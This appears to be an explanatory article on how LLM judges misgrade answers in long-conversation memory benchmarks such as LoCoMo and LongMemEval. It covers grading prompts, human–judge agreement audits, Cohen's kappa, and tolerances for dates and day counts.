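# How LLM judges misgrade dates and partly correct answers in long-conversation tests

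## How does an LLM grade an answer about a long conversation?

Tests of long-term conversational memory measure how well an AI system recalls what people said in dialogues that stretch over weeks or months. The tester gives the system a long chat history, asks questions about it, and compares each reply with a reference answer, called the gold answer. The gold answers together form the test's answer key. Systems phrase their free-text replies differently, so many researchers now leave the comparison to a second large language model (LLM). This LLM judge marks each reply correct or wrong, and the system's score is the share marked correct.

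The judge's marks do not always match those of a human grader. The judge errs mainly on dates and durations, replies about the wrong event, and partial answers, which give only some of the required information or give it too vaguely. A few such errors can matter because developers often compare systems whose scores differ only slightly. *Mem0* (2025), which introduced a memory system of the same name for AI agents, reported judge scores of 68.4% and 66.9% for the system's two versions. That gap is about 24 marks on a test of 1,540 questions.

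### The two most used tests

Most of the evidence on these judges comes from two tests, LoCoMo and LongMemEval. Maharana, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Very Long-Term Conversational Memory of LLM Agents*, built LoCoMo by having pairs of LLM agents chat, each with a persona and a timeline of life events. Human annotators then checked and edited the transcripts for consistency. A conversation averages about 600 turns and 16,000 tokens (the word fragments a language model reads), over up to 32 sessions. The first release had 50 conversations, but the team later kept only the ten longest, according to a note by adymaharana on the project's GitHub page. Recent papers use those ten.

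Those ten conversations come with 1,986 questions, of which papers usually score 1,540. The other 446 are adversarial questions with a misleading premise, and *LycheeMemory V2* (2026) leaves them out on the ground that they fall outside the standard question-answering comparison. *AMA* (2026) divides the 1,540 as follows:

- 841 single-hop questions, which need one fact from one place
- 321 temporal questions, about when things happened and in what order
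- 282 multi-hop questions, which combine facts from several sessions
- 96 open-domain questions, which also call for outside knowledge

The category labels differ between sources. HiMGA's *LoCoMo 数据集说明*, a Chinese-language guide to the data, calls the group of 282 "single-hop", so anyone comparing scores by category should check the counts first. The guide also includes a typical temporal question, "When did Melanie paint a sunrise?", whose gold answer is just the year, 2022.

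*LongMemEval* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) contains 500 questions about chats between one user and an AI assistant, and each question has its own chat history. In the smaller version, LongMemEval-S, a history has about 115,000 tokens in some 50 sessions; in the larger version, it has about 1.5 million tokens in 500 sessions. Human experts filtered and rewrote questions that an LLM had proposed, then broke each answer into separate statements of evidence. An LLM playing the user worked each statement into a chat about something else. For instance, the simulated user mentions buying a new car while asking for help with car insurance. Unrelated chats make up the rest of the history.

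Temporal questions and questions that combine several sessions each make up 27% of LongMemEval. Another 16% test knowledge updates, where a later fact replaces an earlier one. The rest concern a single session and ask for something the user said (14%), something the assistant said (11%), or a recommendation that fits the user's stated preferences (6%). Thirty of the 500 questions have a false premise, and the correct answer is that the history does not contain the information.

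One of the temporal questions is how many months have passed since the user's last museum visit with a friend. The history includes several museum visits, one of them with the user's father, so the system has to find the right visit and count the months from then to the date of the question. The gold answer is "5 months". Another question, which requires a list, is how many musical instruments the user owns. To reach the correct answer of 4, the system has to collect a Korg piano, a Fender electric guitar, a Yamaha acoustic guitar and a Pearl drum set from separate remarks. The drum set comes up only because the user is thinking of selling it.

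### One grading call, step by step

*MGMem* (2026) describes a typical procedure. After the memory system answers, a script fills a fixed template with the question, the gold answer and the system's reply, then sends it to the LLM judge with the grading instructions as a single message. The judge writes one sentence of reasoning and then a label, CORRECT or WRONG, in the machine-readable format JSON. The script keeps only the label. It uses the same template for every system under comparison. LongMemEval's own judge answers "yes" or "no" without writing any reasoning.

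Most settings for the judge call are routine, but some affect the score. *Can LLM Agents Organize Their Own Memory?* (2026) runs its LoCoMo judge at temperature 0, the least random setting, and caps the judge's response at 300 tokens. If a request fails or the label is malformed, the paper counts that evaluation as unresolved rather than as a wrong answer. *A Simple Yet Strong Baseline for Long-Term Conversational Memory of LLM Agents* (2025) runs the judge three times and reports the mean and standard deviation, which shows how much the judge varies between runs but can't reveal an error it makes every time.

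Both papers use GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, as the judge. This is common practice and has continued through several generations of the models being tested. In *Can LLM Agents Organize Their Own Memory?*, for example, GPT-4o-mini grades answers written by the much newer GPT-6 Luna. Keeping the old judge makes new scores easier to compare with old ones, but it also carries the judge's errors into the new scores.

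The judge normally receives no part of the conversation. It compares the system's answer with the gold answer as instructed, and it cannot check either against what the speakers said. Suppose a system answers the museum question with "You last went with a friend on 22 January." That date is five months before the question's date, but LongMemEval's judge receives neither the chat nor the question's date, so it cannot calculate the interval. It also cannot notice a mistake in the gold answer. *Locomo-Plus* (2026) is an exception because it gives its judges evidence from the conversation.

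### Why judges replaced word-overlap scores

LoCoMo did not originally come with an LLM judge. Its own scoring, as EvalScope's *LoCoMo* documentation describes it, applies a rule-based F1 score to ordinary questions and checks for a refusal on the adversarial ones. Token F1 counts the words that the reply and the gold answer have in common. Precision P is the number of shared tokens divided by the length of the reply, recall R is the same number divided by the length of the gold answer, and

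F1 = 2PR / (P + R),

which papers usually multiply by 100. A reply scores well if it contains the gold answer's words and few others.

Token F1 penalises any system that answers in sentences. *Where to Look and What to Use* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks how many doctor's appointments they went to in March. The gold answer is "2". The system replied that there were two doctors, a dentist named Tom and a dermatologist named Mike. The reply is correct, but the paper reports a token F1 of only 7.7 for it.

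The score of 7.7 is a little odd, because "2" and "Two" are different tokens and a plain count would give the printed reply a 0. A 25-token reply with one match would score 7.7, so perhaps the scored reply was longer than the printed one. The argument holds either way, since even a scorer that treated "2" and "Two" as the same word would give the 12-word reply only 15.4.

Word overlap can also give a wrong answer a high score. If the gold answer is "7 May 2023" and a system replies "8 May 2023", two of three tokens match and the F1 is 66.7. That is more than eight times the score Wang and colleagues report for the correct count of appointments.

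The choice of metric can change which system looks better. In Wang and colleagues' results on LongMemEval-S, the system Memory-R1 has a token F1 of 21.5 and MemSkill has 15.6. Under a GPT-4o judge, MemSkill leads with 59.1% to Memory-R1's 45.6%. *MemMachine* (2026) reports F1 and BLEU, another word-overlap measure, but treats the judge's binary mark as the primary score because it best captures whether two answers mean the same thing.

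Xu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *StateTree*, needed an automatic marker to train a model on long dialogues. They found that exact string matching rejected correct answers worded differently from the gold answer, while an LLM judge scored inconsistently and took more computation. They therefore accepted an answer if either method accepted it. This recovers a correct answer that the judge rejects only if it matches the gold answer exactly, and wrong answers that the judge accepts still pass.

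### Strict and generous instructions

A judge also needs a rule for replies that only partly match the gold answer. Most instructions for these replies are of two kinds, one lenient and the other strict.

Strict grading gives credit only when the response contains everything in the gold answer. The standard version comes from LongMemEval, where Wu and colleagues tell the judge to answer "yes" if the response contains the correct answer, is equivalent to it, or includes all the intermediate steps needed to reach it. The judge must answer "no" if the response "only contains a subset of the information required".

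Even this test is lenient in places, because Wu and colleagues wrote separate instructions for several question types. For temporal questions, they accept counts that are off by one. For knowledge updates, they accept a reply that repeats outdated information, as long as it also gives the current answer. Preference questions have a rubric instead of a short gold answer, and the reply need not reflect every point in it.

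In generous grading, the prompt tells the judge to "be generous with your grading" and to accept a reply as long as it "touches on the same topic" as the gold answer. Researchers often call this the Mem0 prompt, and *D-Mem* (2026) reprints it under that name, but the wording first appeared in *MemGPT* (2023). That paper describes a system that manages a language model's long-term memory much as an operating system manages a computer's.

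The original prompt limited that sentence with examples that gave "topic" a narrow meaning. Without them, the sentence would excuse almost any reply. The examples used a question about what someone got on a trip to Hawaii, the gold answer "A shell necklace", and six sample replies with their correct labels. A reply that lists a surfboard, a mug, a necklace and some coasters is CORRECT. A reply that lists the surfboard, the mug and the coasters but no necklace is WRONG, although it is also about souvenirs from Hawaii. A reply could be long-winded and could shorten "shell necklace" to "necklace", but it had to include the item in the gold answer.

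*Mem0* adapted this prompt for LoCoMo. For time questions, it added a clause calling for leniency about date formats and relative expressions, as long as the reply refers to the same date or period. *Relevance Is Not Sufficiency* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) prints a version of the prompt that keeps the instruction to be generous but omits all six sample replies. A judge using that version has no indication that a reply that mentions the mug but not the necklace should fail.

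The two rules differ most clearly when the correct answer is a list. Suppose a question asks which instruments the user owns and a system names three of the four. The reply is wrong under the strict rule because it gives only a subset of the answer, but correct under the generous rule, read literally, because it touches on the topic of the user's instruments.

LoCoMo scores don't always follow the generous rule, nor LongMemEval scores the strict one. Li and colleagues use their Mem0-style judge, with the newer model GPT-5.5, on both tests. Wang and colleagues use a third, much shorter instruction, under which the judge checks only whether the response is correct or equivalent to the reference answer. It has no clause about subsets or topics, so partial answers are graded however the judge model grades them by default. Two papers can therefore both report "accuracy on LongMemEval" even though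 their judges grade an answer with three of four required items differently.

### How researchers compare a judge with people

Researchers check a judge's reliability by having people grade the same replies and comparing the labels. A false acceptance, often called a "false positive" in papers, is a reply that the judge marks correct and human graders mark wrong. A false rejection, or "false negative", is a reply that the judge marks wrong and human graders mark correct. Raw agreement is the share of all replies on which the two labels match.

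An invented set of 100 replies shows how these numbers relate:

| | Humans: correct | Humans: wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: correct | 76 | 12 (false acceptances) |
| Judge: wrong | 4 (false rejections) | 8 |

Raw agreement is 84%, but the judge has accepted 12 of the 20 wrong replies. It reports an accuracy of 88% for a system that the human graders would put at 80%. Wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected replies partly cancel out in the reported accuracy. If there had been 12 of each, the reported accuracy would have been exactly right, even though more individual marks would have been wrong. A paper may report the 12 false acceptances as 12% of all replies or as 60% of the wrong ones.

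Raw agreement also flatters a judge when most replies are correct. A judge that accepted everything would agree with the humans on 80 of these 100 replies without telling a good answer from a bad one. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the raw agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. If humans accept a share h of the replies and the judge accepts a share j, then p_e = hj + (1 − h)(1 − j). A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement at chance level.

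In the example, h is 0.80 and j is 0.88, so p_e is 0.704 + 0.024 = 0.728. Kappa is then (0.84 − 0.728) / (1 − 0.728), or about 0.41, which is much lower than the 84% agreement. The judge that accepts every answer gets a kappa of 0.

Published agreement figures measure different things. Wu and colleagues report that LongMemEval's judge agrees with human experts more than 97% of the time, which is raw agreement. Wang and colleagues report a kappa of 0.92 for LongMemEval-S, but it measures how well two human annotators agreed with each other over 500 replies. It shows that people can mark such answers consistently, but not how closely the judge's marks match theirs.

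## How often do LLM judges and humans disagree, and in which direction?

In five checks published in 2025 and 2026, LLM judges gave the same mark as human graders on roughly 92% to 97% of answers. Two of the judges erred mostly by accepting wrong answers, while another rejected 293 correct answers to LoCoMo questions and accepted only one wrong answer.

The oldest figure comes from Wu and colleagues, who reported more than 97% agreement for LongMemEval, using GPT-4o as the judge with the test's own instructions. On 500 questions, 97% agreement allows 15 wrong marks, and the figure does not show whether those marks raise or lower a system's score. It also applies only to that judge with those instructions. Later papers often change one or both, so they need their own checks.

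Some of those checks are very small. Hu, Gao and colleagues (2026), who built the memory system EverMemOS, checked 25 questions from LoCoMo and 25 from LongMemEval. A judge that errs on one answer in 20 has a 28% chance of making no errors in 25 answers, so a sample of that size can expose a bad judge but can't distinguish a good one from a mediocre one.

*EvalMem* (2026), which diagnoses why memory systems fail, describes a larger and more careful check. It used 120 answers drawn at random from the tests LoCoMo, LongMemEval-S and the paper's own DynaMem-Bench, in which facts about the user change over time. The judge was GPT-5-mini. Three trained annotators first practised on 30 other examples. Two then labelled each answer independently, and the third settled disagreements. The annotators saw only the question, the gold answer and the reply, not the judge's mark or the system's name. They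 were told to accept paraphrases and, for unanswerable questions, to accept only a clear refusal or admission that the evidence was insufficient.

The judge matched the annotators on 116 of the 120 answers, or 96.7%, with a kappa of 0.91. With a sample this size, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 8%. The four disagreements involved long answers that mixed the correct value with outdated details, replies that hedged before guessing at an unanswerable question, and time answers that reworded the gold answer's interval.

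*EvalMem* does not break the judge's four errors down by direction. An agreement of 96.7% and a kappa of 0.91 imply that the annotators accepted roughly three quarters of the answers, which leaves about 30 wrong ones. The judge passed about 13% of these wrong answers if all four errors were false acceptances, and none if all four were false rejections.

### What 93% agreement can hide

In *REMEM*, Shu, Jonnalagedda and colleagues (2026) do report the direction of disagreement. Their system, REMem, stores dated summaries of events and linked facts in a graph. To test their judge, they had people mark the answers to 100 randomly chosen LoCoMo samples as correct or wrong. The judge used Mem0's generous prompt and probably ran on GPT-4.1-mini, the paper's default model.

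The judge and the humans agreed on 93 answers. In five of the other seven, the judge accepted an answer that the humans called wrong because it gave an incomplete list or contained an error in reasoning about time. In the remaining two, it failed to recognise a valid paraphrase. The humans accepted 71 answers in all and the judge accepted 74, which is enough to fill in the whole table:

| | Humans: correct | Humans: wrong | Total |
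|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: correct | 69 | 5 | 74 |
| Judge: wrong | 2 | 24 | 26 |
| Total | 71 | 29 | 100 |

For kappa, the agreement expected by chance is

p_e = 0.71 × 0.74 + 0.29 × 0.26 = 0.601,

so

κ = (0.93 − 0.601) / (1 − 0.601) ≈ 0.82.

Shu and colleagues report a correlation of 0.827 between the judge's marks and the human ones, and the four counts in the table give the same number. Token F1 is a worse measure than the judge, since its correlation with the human marks is only 0.55.

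The judge is still fairly weak at catching wrong answers. It accepted 5 of the 29 answers that the humans rejected (17%), but rejected only 2 of the 71 that they accepted (3%). The 93% agreement rate obscures this weakness because most of the answers were correct, and kappa does too because it treats both kinds of error alike. The 17% is imprecise because it comes from only 29 answers, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 35%. A random sample contains only the wrong answers that the systems happened to produce, but researchers who write wrong answers deliberately can include as many as they like.

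The effect on a reported score depends on how good the system is. Let a be the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts and b the share of correct answers that it rejects. A system with true accuracy h then receives the score

a + (1 − a − b)h.

With the rates from this sample, that comes to 0.17 + 0.80h. A system that is right 70% of the time would score about 73%, and one that is right 50% of the time would score about 57%. The judge adds three points to the better system and seven to the worse one, so a true gap of 20 points shrinks to 16. This assumes the judge's error rates are the same for every system, but a much larger audit suggests they differ.

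### An audit of 5,068 marks

*LAZYMEM* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that stores messages unprocessed and condenses the relevant ones only when a question arrives. An LLM judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro at temperature 0, marked 13 methods on 100 LongMemEval questions and 12 methods on 314 LoCoMo questions. People then checked all 5,068 marks behind the main results.

Three expert annotators reviewed each mark independently, and the majority decided. They saw the question, the gold answer, the system's reply and the judge's mark. They could also consult the full conversation when they were unsure whether a reply was correct or suspected a mistake in the gold answer. For replies that the judge had accepted, they also checked names, numbers and consistency with other systems' replies.

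On LongMemEval, the judge made 18 false rejections and 16 false acceptances in 1,300 marks. Its 97.4% agreement rate was very close to what Wu and colleagues found with a different judge model. On LoCoMo, it made 293 false rejections and one false acceptance in 3,768 marks, for 92.2% agreement. Agreement across both tests was 93.5%, but this combined figure doesn't show that the errors were split almost evenly on LongMemEval and were nearly all false rejections on LoCoMo.

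The judge rarely accepted wrong answers on LoCoMo, even though there were many. The published scores imply that the annotators considered about 1,290 of the replies wrong, and the judge accepted only one of them. It also rejected about 12% of the correct replies, and these mistakes made up nearly one in five of its rejections.

Yu and colleagues use the counts to correct each method's score:

corrected score = raw score + (false rejections − false acceptances) / N,

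where N is the number of questions. For the memory system LightMem on LoCoMo, the raw score is 47%, and the correction is (36 − 1) / 314, or 11 points, which gives 58%. The corrected score is simply the share of replies that the annotators accepted. The formula therefore needs a human label for every reply it corrects, and the correction for one system can't be carried over to another.

The corrections do vary a lot. Five of the 12 methods on LoCoMo show the range:

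| Method | Judge's score | False rejections | False acceptances | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LazyMem with a 32-billion-parameter model | 69% | 18 | 0 | 75% |
| NanoMemory | 68% | 13 | 0 | 72% |
| Plain retrieval of 50 messages | 66% | 25 | 0 | 74% |
| LightMem | 47% | 36 | 1 | 58% |
| Mem0 | 45% | 35 | 0 | 56% |

The judge rejected about 6% of NanoMemory's correct replies but about 20% of LightMem's and Mem0's. This uneven grading is enough to change the ranking, since the judge's marks put NanoMemory ahead of plain retrieval, which only gives the answering model the 50 best-matching messages, while the annotators' marks put it behind.

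On LongMemEval, the judge's errors balanced out across the 13 methods but still reversed the ranking of two of them, Mem0 and MemT. The judge scored Mem0 at 64% and MemT at 61%, but it had wrongly rejected five of MemT's replies and wrongly accepted three of Mem0's. Correcting all the errors puts MemT ahead, 65% to 62%.

Yu and colleagues identify four common patterns in the judge's errors:

- It rejected an equivalent answer because of its form, such as "3" against "3 weddings", or "45 minutes" against "45 minutes each way".
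- It accepted a wrong answer that shared keywords with the gold answer, for instance the right entity with the wrong length of time.
- It did not recognise that a relative time expression, such as "last week" or "tomorrow", referred to the date in the gold answer.
- It ignored a correct answer because the reply also contained a caution such as "no exact date is given".

Only the second pattern produces false acceptances. The paper does not count how often each pattern occurred, so the share of the 293 that involves dates is unknown.

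This is by far the largest human check of a judge on these two tests, but the annotators saw the judge's mark and may have tended to agree with it. A blind audit might have found more errors of both kinds. The paper also doesn't mention hiding which system wrote each reply. The LongMemEval audit found no errors in 200 marks for the two versions of LazyMem, compared with 34 in 1,100 for the other 11 methods. This difference may not come from bias, since the better version gave only seven wrong answers that a judge could have accepted, but a blind audit would have removed the doubt.

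The 3,768 LoCoMo marks are also not fully independent. They come from 314 questions about two conversations, so one awkwardly worded gold answer can produce up to 12 errors. In principle, as few as 36 questions with such answers could account for all 293 false rejections. The 314 questions also include 19 with faulty gold answers, so some of the errors may be in the answer key rather than in the judge's grading.

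It is also unclear what instructions the LoCoMo judge followed. Yu and colleagues write that for both tests they used the official scripts and judge prompts from the original papers and changed only the judge model. LongMemEval has an official judge prompt, but LoCoMo originally used token F1, so it had none. Their paper includes the prompts for LazyMem's own components but not the one used to grade the answers.

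The judge probably didn't use the generous Mem0 prompt. That prompt tells the judge to accept anything on the right topic, so a judge using it would likely have passed more than one wrong answer in about 1,290. A strict prompt, perhaps LongMemEval's, would fit the errors better, but this is an inference that the paper does not confirm. Until someone identifies the prompt, the 293 to 1 split can't count as evidence about LoCoMo's usual judge.

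### Checking the judge against fixed rules

Human labels are expensive, but a program can mark some simple answers. In *MEMLENS*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) used such answers to check a judge on a much larger scale. The MemLens test has 789 questions about conversations that mix text and images. The judge, Qwen3-VL-235B, is a large open model that reads both, and its instructions include a separate criterion for each question type.

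Seven of the nine question types have answers in a fixed form, such as a number, a date, yes or no, or a refusal. For these, Ren and colleagues wrote rules that convert each reply to a standard form and compare it with the gold answer. They applied the rules to 12,234 replies from 27 vision-language models and seven memory systems, all for conversations of 32,000 tokens, the shortest length.

| Question type | Replies | Judge accepts, rule rejects | Judge rejects, rule accepts |
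|---|---|---|---|
| Putting events in order | 661 | 12.6% | 0.0% |
| Giving a date | 2,285 | 8.6% | 3.1% |
| Refusing an unanswerable question | 2,583 | 5.7% | 1.4% |
| Yes or no | 1,082 | 5.2% | 0.1% |
| Choosing the longer of two durations | 2,632 | 5.0% | 0.0% |
| Counting | 1,551 | 1.7% | 0.7% |
| Arithmetic | 1,440 | 1.4% | 0.1% |
| All | 12,234 | 5.4% | 1.0% |

The judge was too lenient far more often than too harsh. It scored the replies at 42.3% accuracy on average, compared with 37.8% under the rules. The table shows percentages of all replies, but of the replies that the rules marked wrong, the judge accepted about 9%.

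Dates make up less than a fifth of the replies but nearly 60% of the cases in which the judge rejected an answer that the rule accepted. Ordering questions have the highest rate of false acceptances, which Ren and colleagues attribute to the judge giving partial credit for nearly correct sequences.

Some of the 5.4% may be errors in the rules, because the program can fail to extract a right date from a long explanation when the judge grades it correctly. A separate human check makes it unlikely that this explains the whole pattern. Three annotators labelled 484 replies and discussed disagreements until they reached consensus. The judge agreed with them on 93.6% of replies, with a kappa of 0.86. Of its 31 errors, 29 were false acceptances and two were false rejections.

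Ren and colleagues picked more than half of the human sample's core from difficult cases, so its error rate does not describe the test as a whole. Ten of the 29 false acceptances were hedging phrases that the judge had counted as refusals, and nine of those came from earlier runs that are no longer used in the published scores. Another 11 were partial matches on short factual answers. The rule-based check doesn't cover those questions, so the rules don't fully explain the leniency.

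Ren and colleagues conclude that the leniency "does not reorder the leaderboard top". That holds for the top five, which are the same systems under both kinds of marking, but not for the top ten. GLM-4.6V, the "thinking" version of Qwen3-VL-235B, and Mem0 running on GPT-4.1-mini all drop out of the top ten when rules replace the judge.

Across all 34 systems, the rank correlation between the two sets of scores is 0.78, where 1 would mean an identical order. This is a strong correlation, but many systems could still change places. The three that dropped out all wrote long justifications that the judge credited and the rules rejected. The paper does not report how many of those replies contained the right answer, so it is unclear whether the three systems deserved their places. The ranking is not stable enough to show whether Mem0 belongs in the top ten.

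### Why the errors point in different directions

The checks are easier to compare when each kind of error is expressed as a share of the answers where it could occur. Yu and colleagues' LoCoMo figures are approximate because they come from rounded scores.

| Check | Judge model | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shu and colleagues, LoCoMo | probably GPT-4.1-mini | 17% | 3% |
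| Ren and colleagues, MemLens, against rules | Qwen3-VL-235B | 9% | 3% |
| Yu and colleagues, LongMemEval | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 5% | 2% |
| Yu and colleagues, LoCoMo | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.1% | 12% |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro graded both tests for Yu and colleagues, but its errors were balanced on one and almost entirely false rejections on the other, so the choice of judge model cannot fully explain the direction of the errors. The difference must have come from something in the LoCoMo set-up, whether the instructions, the questions, the gold answers or the way people checked the grades. Models may still differ in leniency, but measuring that requires several judges to grade the same answers under the same prompt.

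The judges' instructions are a likely cause of the disagreement. The judge with the highest rate of false acceptances used the generous Mem0 prompt, which would be expected to let incomplete lists through. MemLens instructs its judge to grade the answer when a reply contains both hesitation and a clear answer. The LoCoMo judge in Yu and colleagues' audit did the opposite when it marked a correct answer wrong because of a cautious remark.

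The style of the replies also affects grading, and it depends partly on the answering system's prompt. Yu and colleagues told their answering model to say what was missing if the stored information was insufficient. That invites remarks such as "no exact date is given", and the system then loses marks for them. MemLens told its vision-language models to output only the answer, but its judge was too lenient towards replies of one to three words, and Ren and colleagues corrected the scores of six models for this. The same judge also credited the long justifications that the rules rejected, so length alone doesn't predict which way a judge will err.

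The human graders did not all have the same information. The *EvalMem* annotators saw only the question, the gold answer and the reply, so they compared texts as the judge did. Yu and colleagues' annotators could also open the conversation. Suppose the gold answer is a date and the system replies "last week". An annotator can look up when the speaker said it, count back and accept the reply. If the judge rejects the reply, that is an error by the annotators' standard, but no judge could reliably avoid it without knowing the date of the conversation.

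## Why do judges misgrade dates, durations and relative time?

Answers about time are hard to grade mainly because the judge usually doesn't know when the conversation took place, and because its instructions tend not to specify how close an answer has to be. Tests that do set a tolerance differ in how much error they allow.

### Date formats

The simplest case is a date written in another format. *Harnessing Temporal Databases for Systematic Evaluation of Factual Time-Sensitive Question-Answering* (2025) uses an LLM judge so that "26 Jan 2025" can match "2025/01/26". *Beyond Dialogue Time* (Su, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reprints a version of the generous LoCoMo prompt, under which the judge should accept "May 7th" for "7 May".

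Dates written only in numbers are harder to grade because "03/04/2025" means 3 April in Britain and 4 March in the United States. *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), which tests date questions in several languages, removes this ambiguity by giving its GPT-4o judge a list of accepted spellings for each gold date. The judge still matched the human graders' majority verdict on only 87% of 250 answers, while the humans agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.89. The mismatches include every kind of disagreement, not just those over date formats, and the questions were not about dialogue.

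### Relative time expressions

Under the generous prompt, the judge should accept a relative expression such as "last Tuesday" if it refers to "the same date or time period" as the gold answer. *AMA* has a similar rule under the heading "Temporal Flexibility", and *Latent Personal Memory* (2026) uses the generous prompt's wording with a newer judge, GPT-5-mini. None of these instructions includes the date of the conversation, so the judge cannot check a relative date and must either trust the reply or reject it. The judge that Yu and colleagues audited sometimes rejected correct replies.

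The date of the question would not always help either. LoCoMo's questions have no dates, as Su and colleagues point out, so "last Tuesday" has no fixed meaning when the system answers. It makes sense only as a phrase copied from a particular message.

How often systems copy such phrases depends partly on their instructions. *Discovering Effective Agent Memory Designs through Program Evolution* (2026) tells its answering model to use words from the conversation where possible and, on temporal questions, to work out "an approximate date" from the date of the conversation. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Long-Horizon Memory for Multi-Party Collaborative Dialogues*, test memory systems on simulated workplace group chats in a benchmark called EverMemBench. They instead tell the systems always to convert relative expressions into specific dates, months or years, which gives the judge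 something it can compare.

Some phrases stay vague even when the date of the question is known. Su and colleagues describe a question asked on Tuesday 30 May 2023 about something the user did "last weekend". Their software converts the phrase to 22–28 May, the whole previous week, while most people would take it to mean 27–28 May. A reply of "24 May" would therefore be correct under the software's reading but not the ordinary one.

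Gold answers can be relative too. In an example from Shu and colleagues, the question is when Nate is hosting a gaming party, and the gold answer is "the weekend after 3 June 2022". Their system answered "18–19 June 2022". Since 3 June was a Friday, the gold answer could mean 4–5 June or, more loosely, 11–12 June, but not 18–19 June. The judge can work this out without the conversation, but only if it gets the day of the week right.

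*Locomo-Plus* does show its judge evidence from the conversation, which can change the grade. In one example, a system placed an event on a Saturday, and two human graders marked the answer wrong because the gold answer gave a different weekday. The judge accepted it because the dialogue supported Saturday. This is a false acceptance by the usual definition, although the judge was right and the error was in the answer key. In *We audited LoCoMo*, penfieldlabs also found temporal reasoning errors in the answer key.

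### Answers that are too coarse or too fine

A system may give the month when the gold answer gives the day. *Judging the Judges* (2024), a study of LLM judges on general questions, explicitly counts "December" as wrong if the reference answer is "December 20". LongMemEval's strict instructions suggest the same grade, since the month is only part of the required information. The generous wording is less clear. December includes the 20th but is not the same time period as that day, so a judge could reasonably decide either way.

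The reverse case, where the reply is more specific than the gold answer, is harder to check. If a system replies "14 August 2022" to LoCoMo's question about when Melanie painted a sunrise, the year matches the gold answer, "2022", and a judge will probably accept it, even if she painted it in March. *Judging the Judges* sensibly allows extra detail as long as it is not incorrect, but a judge that sees only "2022" cannot check the day and month.

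### A correct date with a caveat

In Yu and colleagues' audit, the judge rejected correct answers because of caveats, which can look like refusals. A judge may read "She moved on 12 March, although no exact date is given" as declining to answer, even if the date is right.

Some grading rules encourage that reading. The guidelines in *Judging the Judges* require that extra information not contrast with the rest of the answer, and the caveat arguably does. The number of labels also matters. *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* lets its judge choose between correct, incorrect and not attempted, so a reply that the judge mistakes for a refusal is marked as not attempted, and researchers can inspect that category. With only two labels, the same reply would be counted among the other wrong answers.

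### Counting days

From 4 April to 10 April is six days if the count leaves out the first day, and seven if it includes both ends. People count both ways, and both methods appear in EverMemBench's gold answers. One question asks how many days passed between the start of a task on 4 April and its completion on 10 April. The gold answer is 7 days, and Hu and colleagues list "6 days" as a typical wrong answer. Another question asks for the time from 15 May to 4 August, and its gold answer is 81 days. Counting both ends would give 82. A system that counts consistently will therefore miss one of the two gold answers by a day.

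Some of LongMemEval's gold answers deal with this by accepting the count with or without the last day. Several appear in the question-by-question results that Vectorize publishes for its memory system, Hindsight. One question asks how many days passed between the user buying running shoes on 10 January and noticing a broken shoelace on 24 January. The gold answer is 14 days, with 15 also acceptable "including the last day". Another gold answer gives the time from 10 February to 1 March as 19 or 20 days.

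Other ranges account for vague statements by the user. In another example from Vectorize, the question is how long the user had owned a rug before rearranging the furniture. On 26 May, the user said that they had bought the rug "a month ago" and moved the furniture "three weeks ago". The gold answer is "One week. Answers ranging from 7 days to 10 days are also acceptable." A month has 28 to 31 days, so subtracting three weeks leaves 7 to 10 days. Hindsight answered "approximately 9 days", and the judge accepted it, citing the range.

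Ranges like these put the tolerance in the gold answer, where the judge can see it. They also limit the tolerance to values that a reasonable person could infer from the conversation.

### LongMemEval's off-by-one tolerance

LongMemEval also has a general rule for its 133 temporal questions: "do not penalize off-by-one errors for the number of days." The rule also covers weeks, months and other units. For example, the judge should accept a prediction of 19 days when the answer is 18. *LightMem* (2025), *LiCoMemory* (2025) and Su and colleagues reprint the clause word for word, so it affects grading beyond the original paper.

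An error of one means something different in each unit, and its relative size also depends on the gold answer:

| Gold answer | Other answers the clause accepts | Relative error |
|---|---|---|
| 18 days | 17 or 19 days | 6% |
| 5 months | 4 or 6 months | 20% |
| 2 months | 1 or 3 months | 50% |
| 1 month | 0 or 2 months | 100% |

An answer of 19 days instead of 18 could easily come from counting both the first and last day. The clause treats an answer of two months instead of one the same way, even though that error doubles the duration.

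Vectorize lists a real question that corresponds to the 2-month row. It asks how many months before the user's anniversary Rachel got engaged. The engagement was on 15 May and the anniversary is on 22 July, so the gold answer is 2. Someone might defend 3 by counting May, June and July as three months. The clause also accepts 1, which no ordinary way of counting gives.

The clause does help with rounding. In another question from Vectorize, the user finished a degree on 17 November 2022 and submitted a master's thesis on 15 May 2023, two days short of six months later. The gold answer is "6 months", but a system that counts only completed months will answer 5. A judge with the off-by-one clause will probably accept 5, correctly, but it will probably also accept 7, which is more than a month too long.

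For day counts, the clause often overlaps with the ranges. One gold answer listed by Vectorize reads "18 days. 19 days (including the last day) is also acceptable." The clause's own example uses the same two numbers, so the range already covers that case. If the judge applies the clause on top of the range, it will also accept 17 and 20 days, and for the rug it would accept 6 to 11 days instead of 7 to 10. It is unclear from the instructions whether the judge should combine the two tolerances.

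The tolerance can also hide a memory error. If a system answering LongMemEval's museum question counts from the wrong visit, one month before or after the right one, its answer is off by one and the judge should accept it.

### EverMemBench's one-day window

EverMemBench's prompt accepts dates that are one day early or late, on the ground that software may handle time zones differently. All the simulated messages have times between 09:00 and 18:00, so a time zone conversion can change a message's date only if it moves the time at least six hours forward or more than nine hours back.

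The one-day window also makes it harder to see whether a system can tell the date of an event from the date of the conversation. Su and colleagues describe a user who mentions on 28 May a trip that takes place on 29 May. Many memory systems file the trip under the date of the message, and Su and colleagues built theirs partly to fix this. A system that makes this mistake will say the trip was on 28 May, and a judge with a one-day window will accept the answer. The same goes for anything a speaker describes as happening "yesterday" or "tomorrow".

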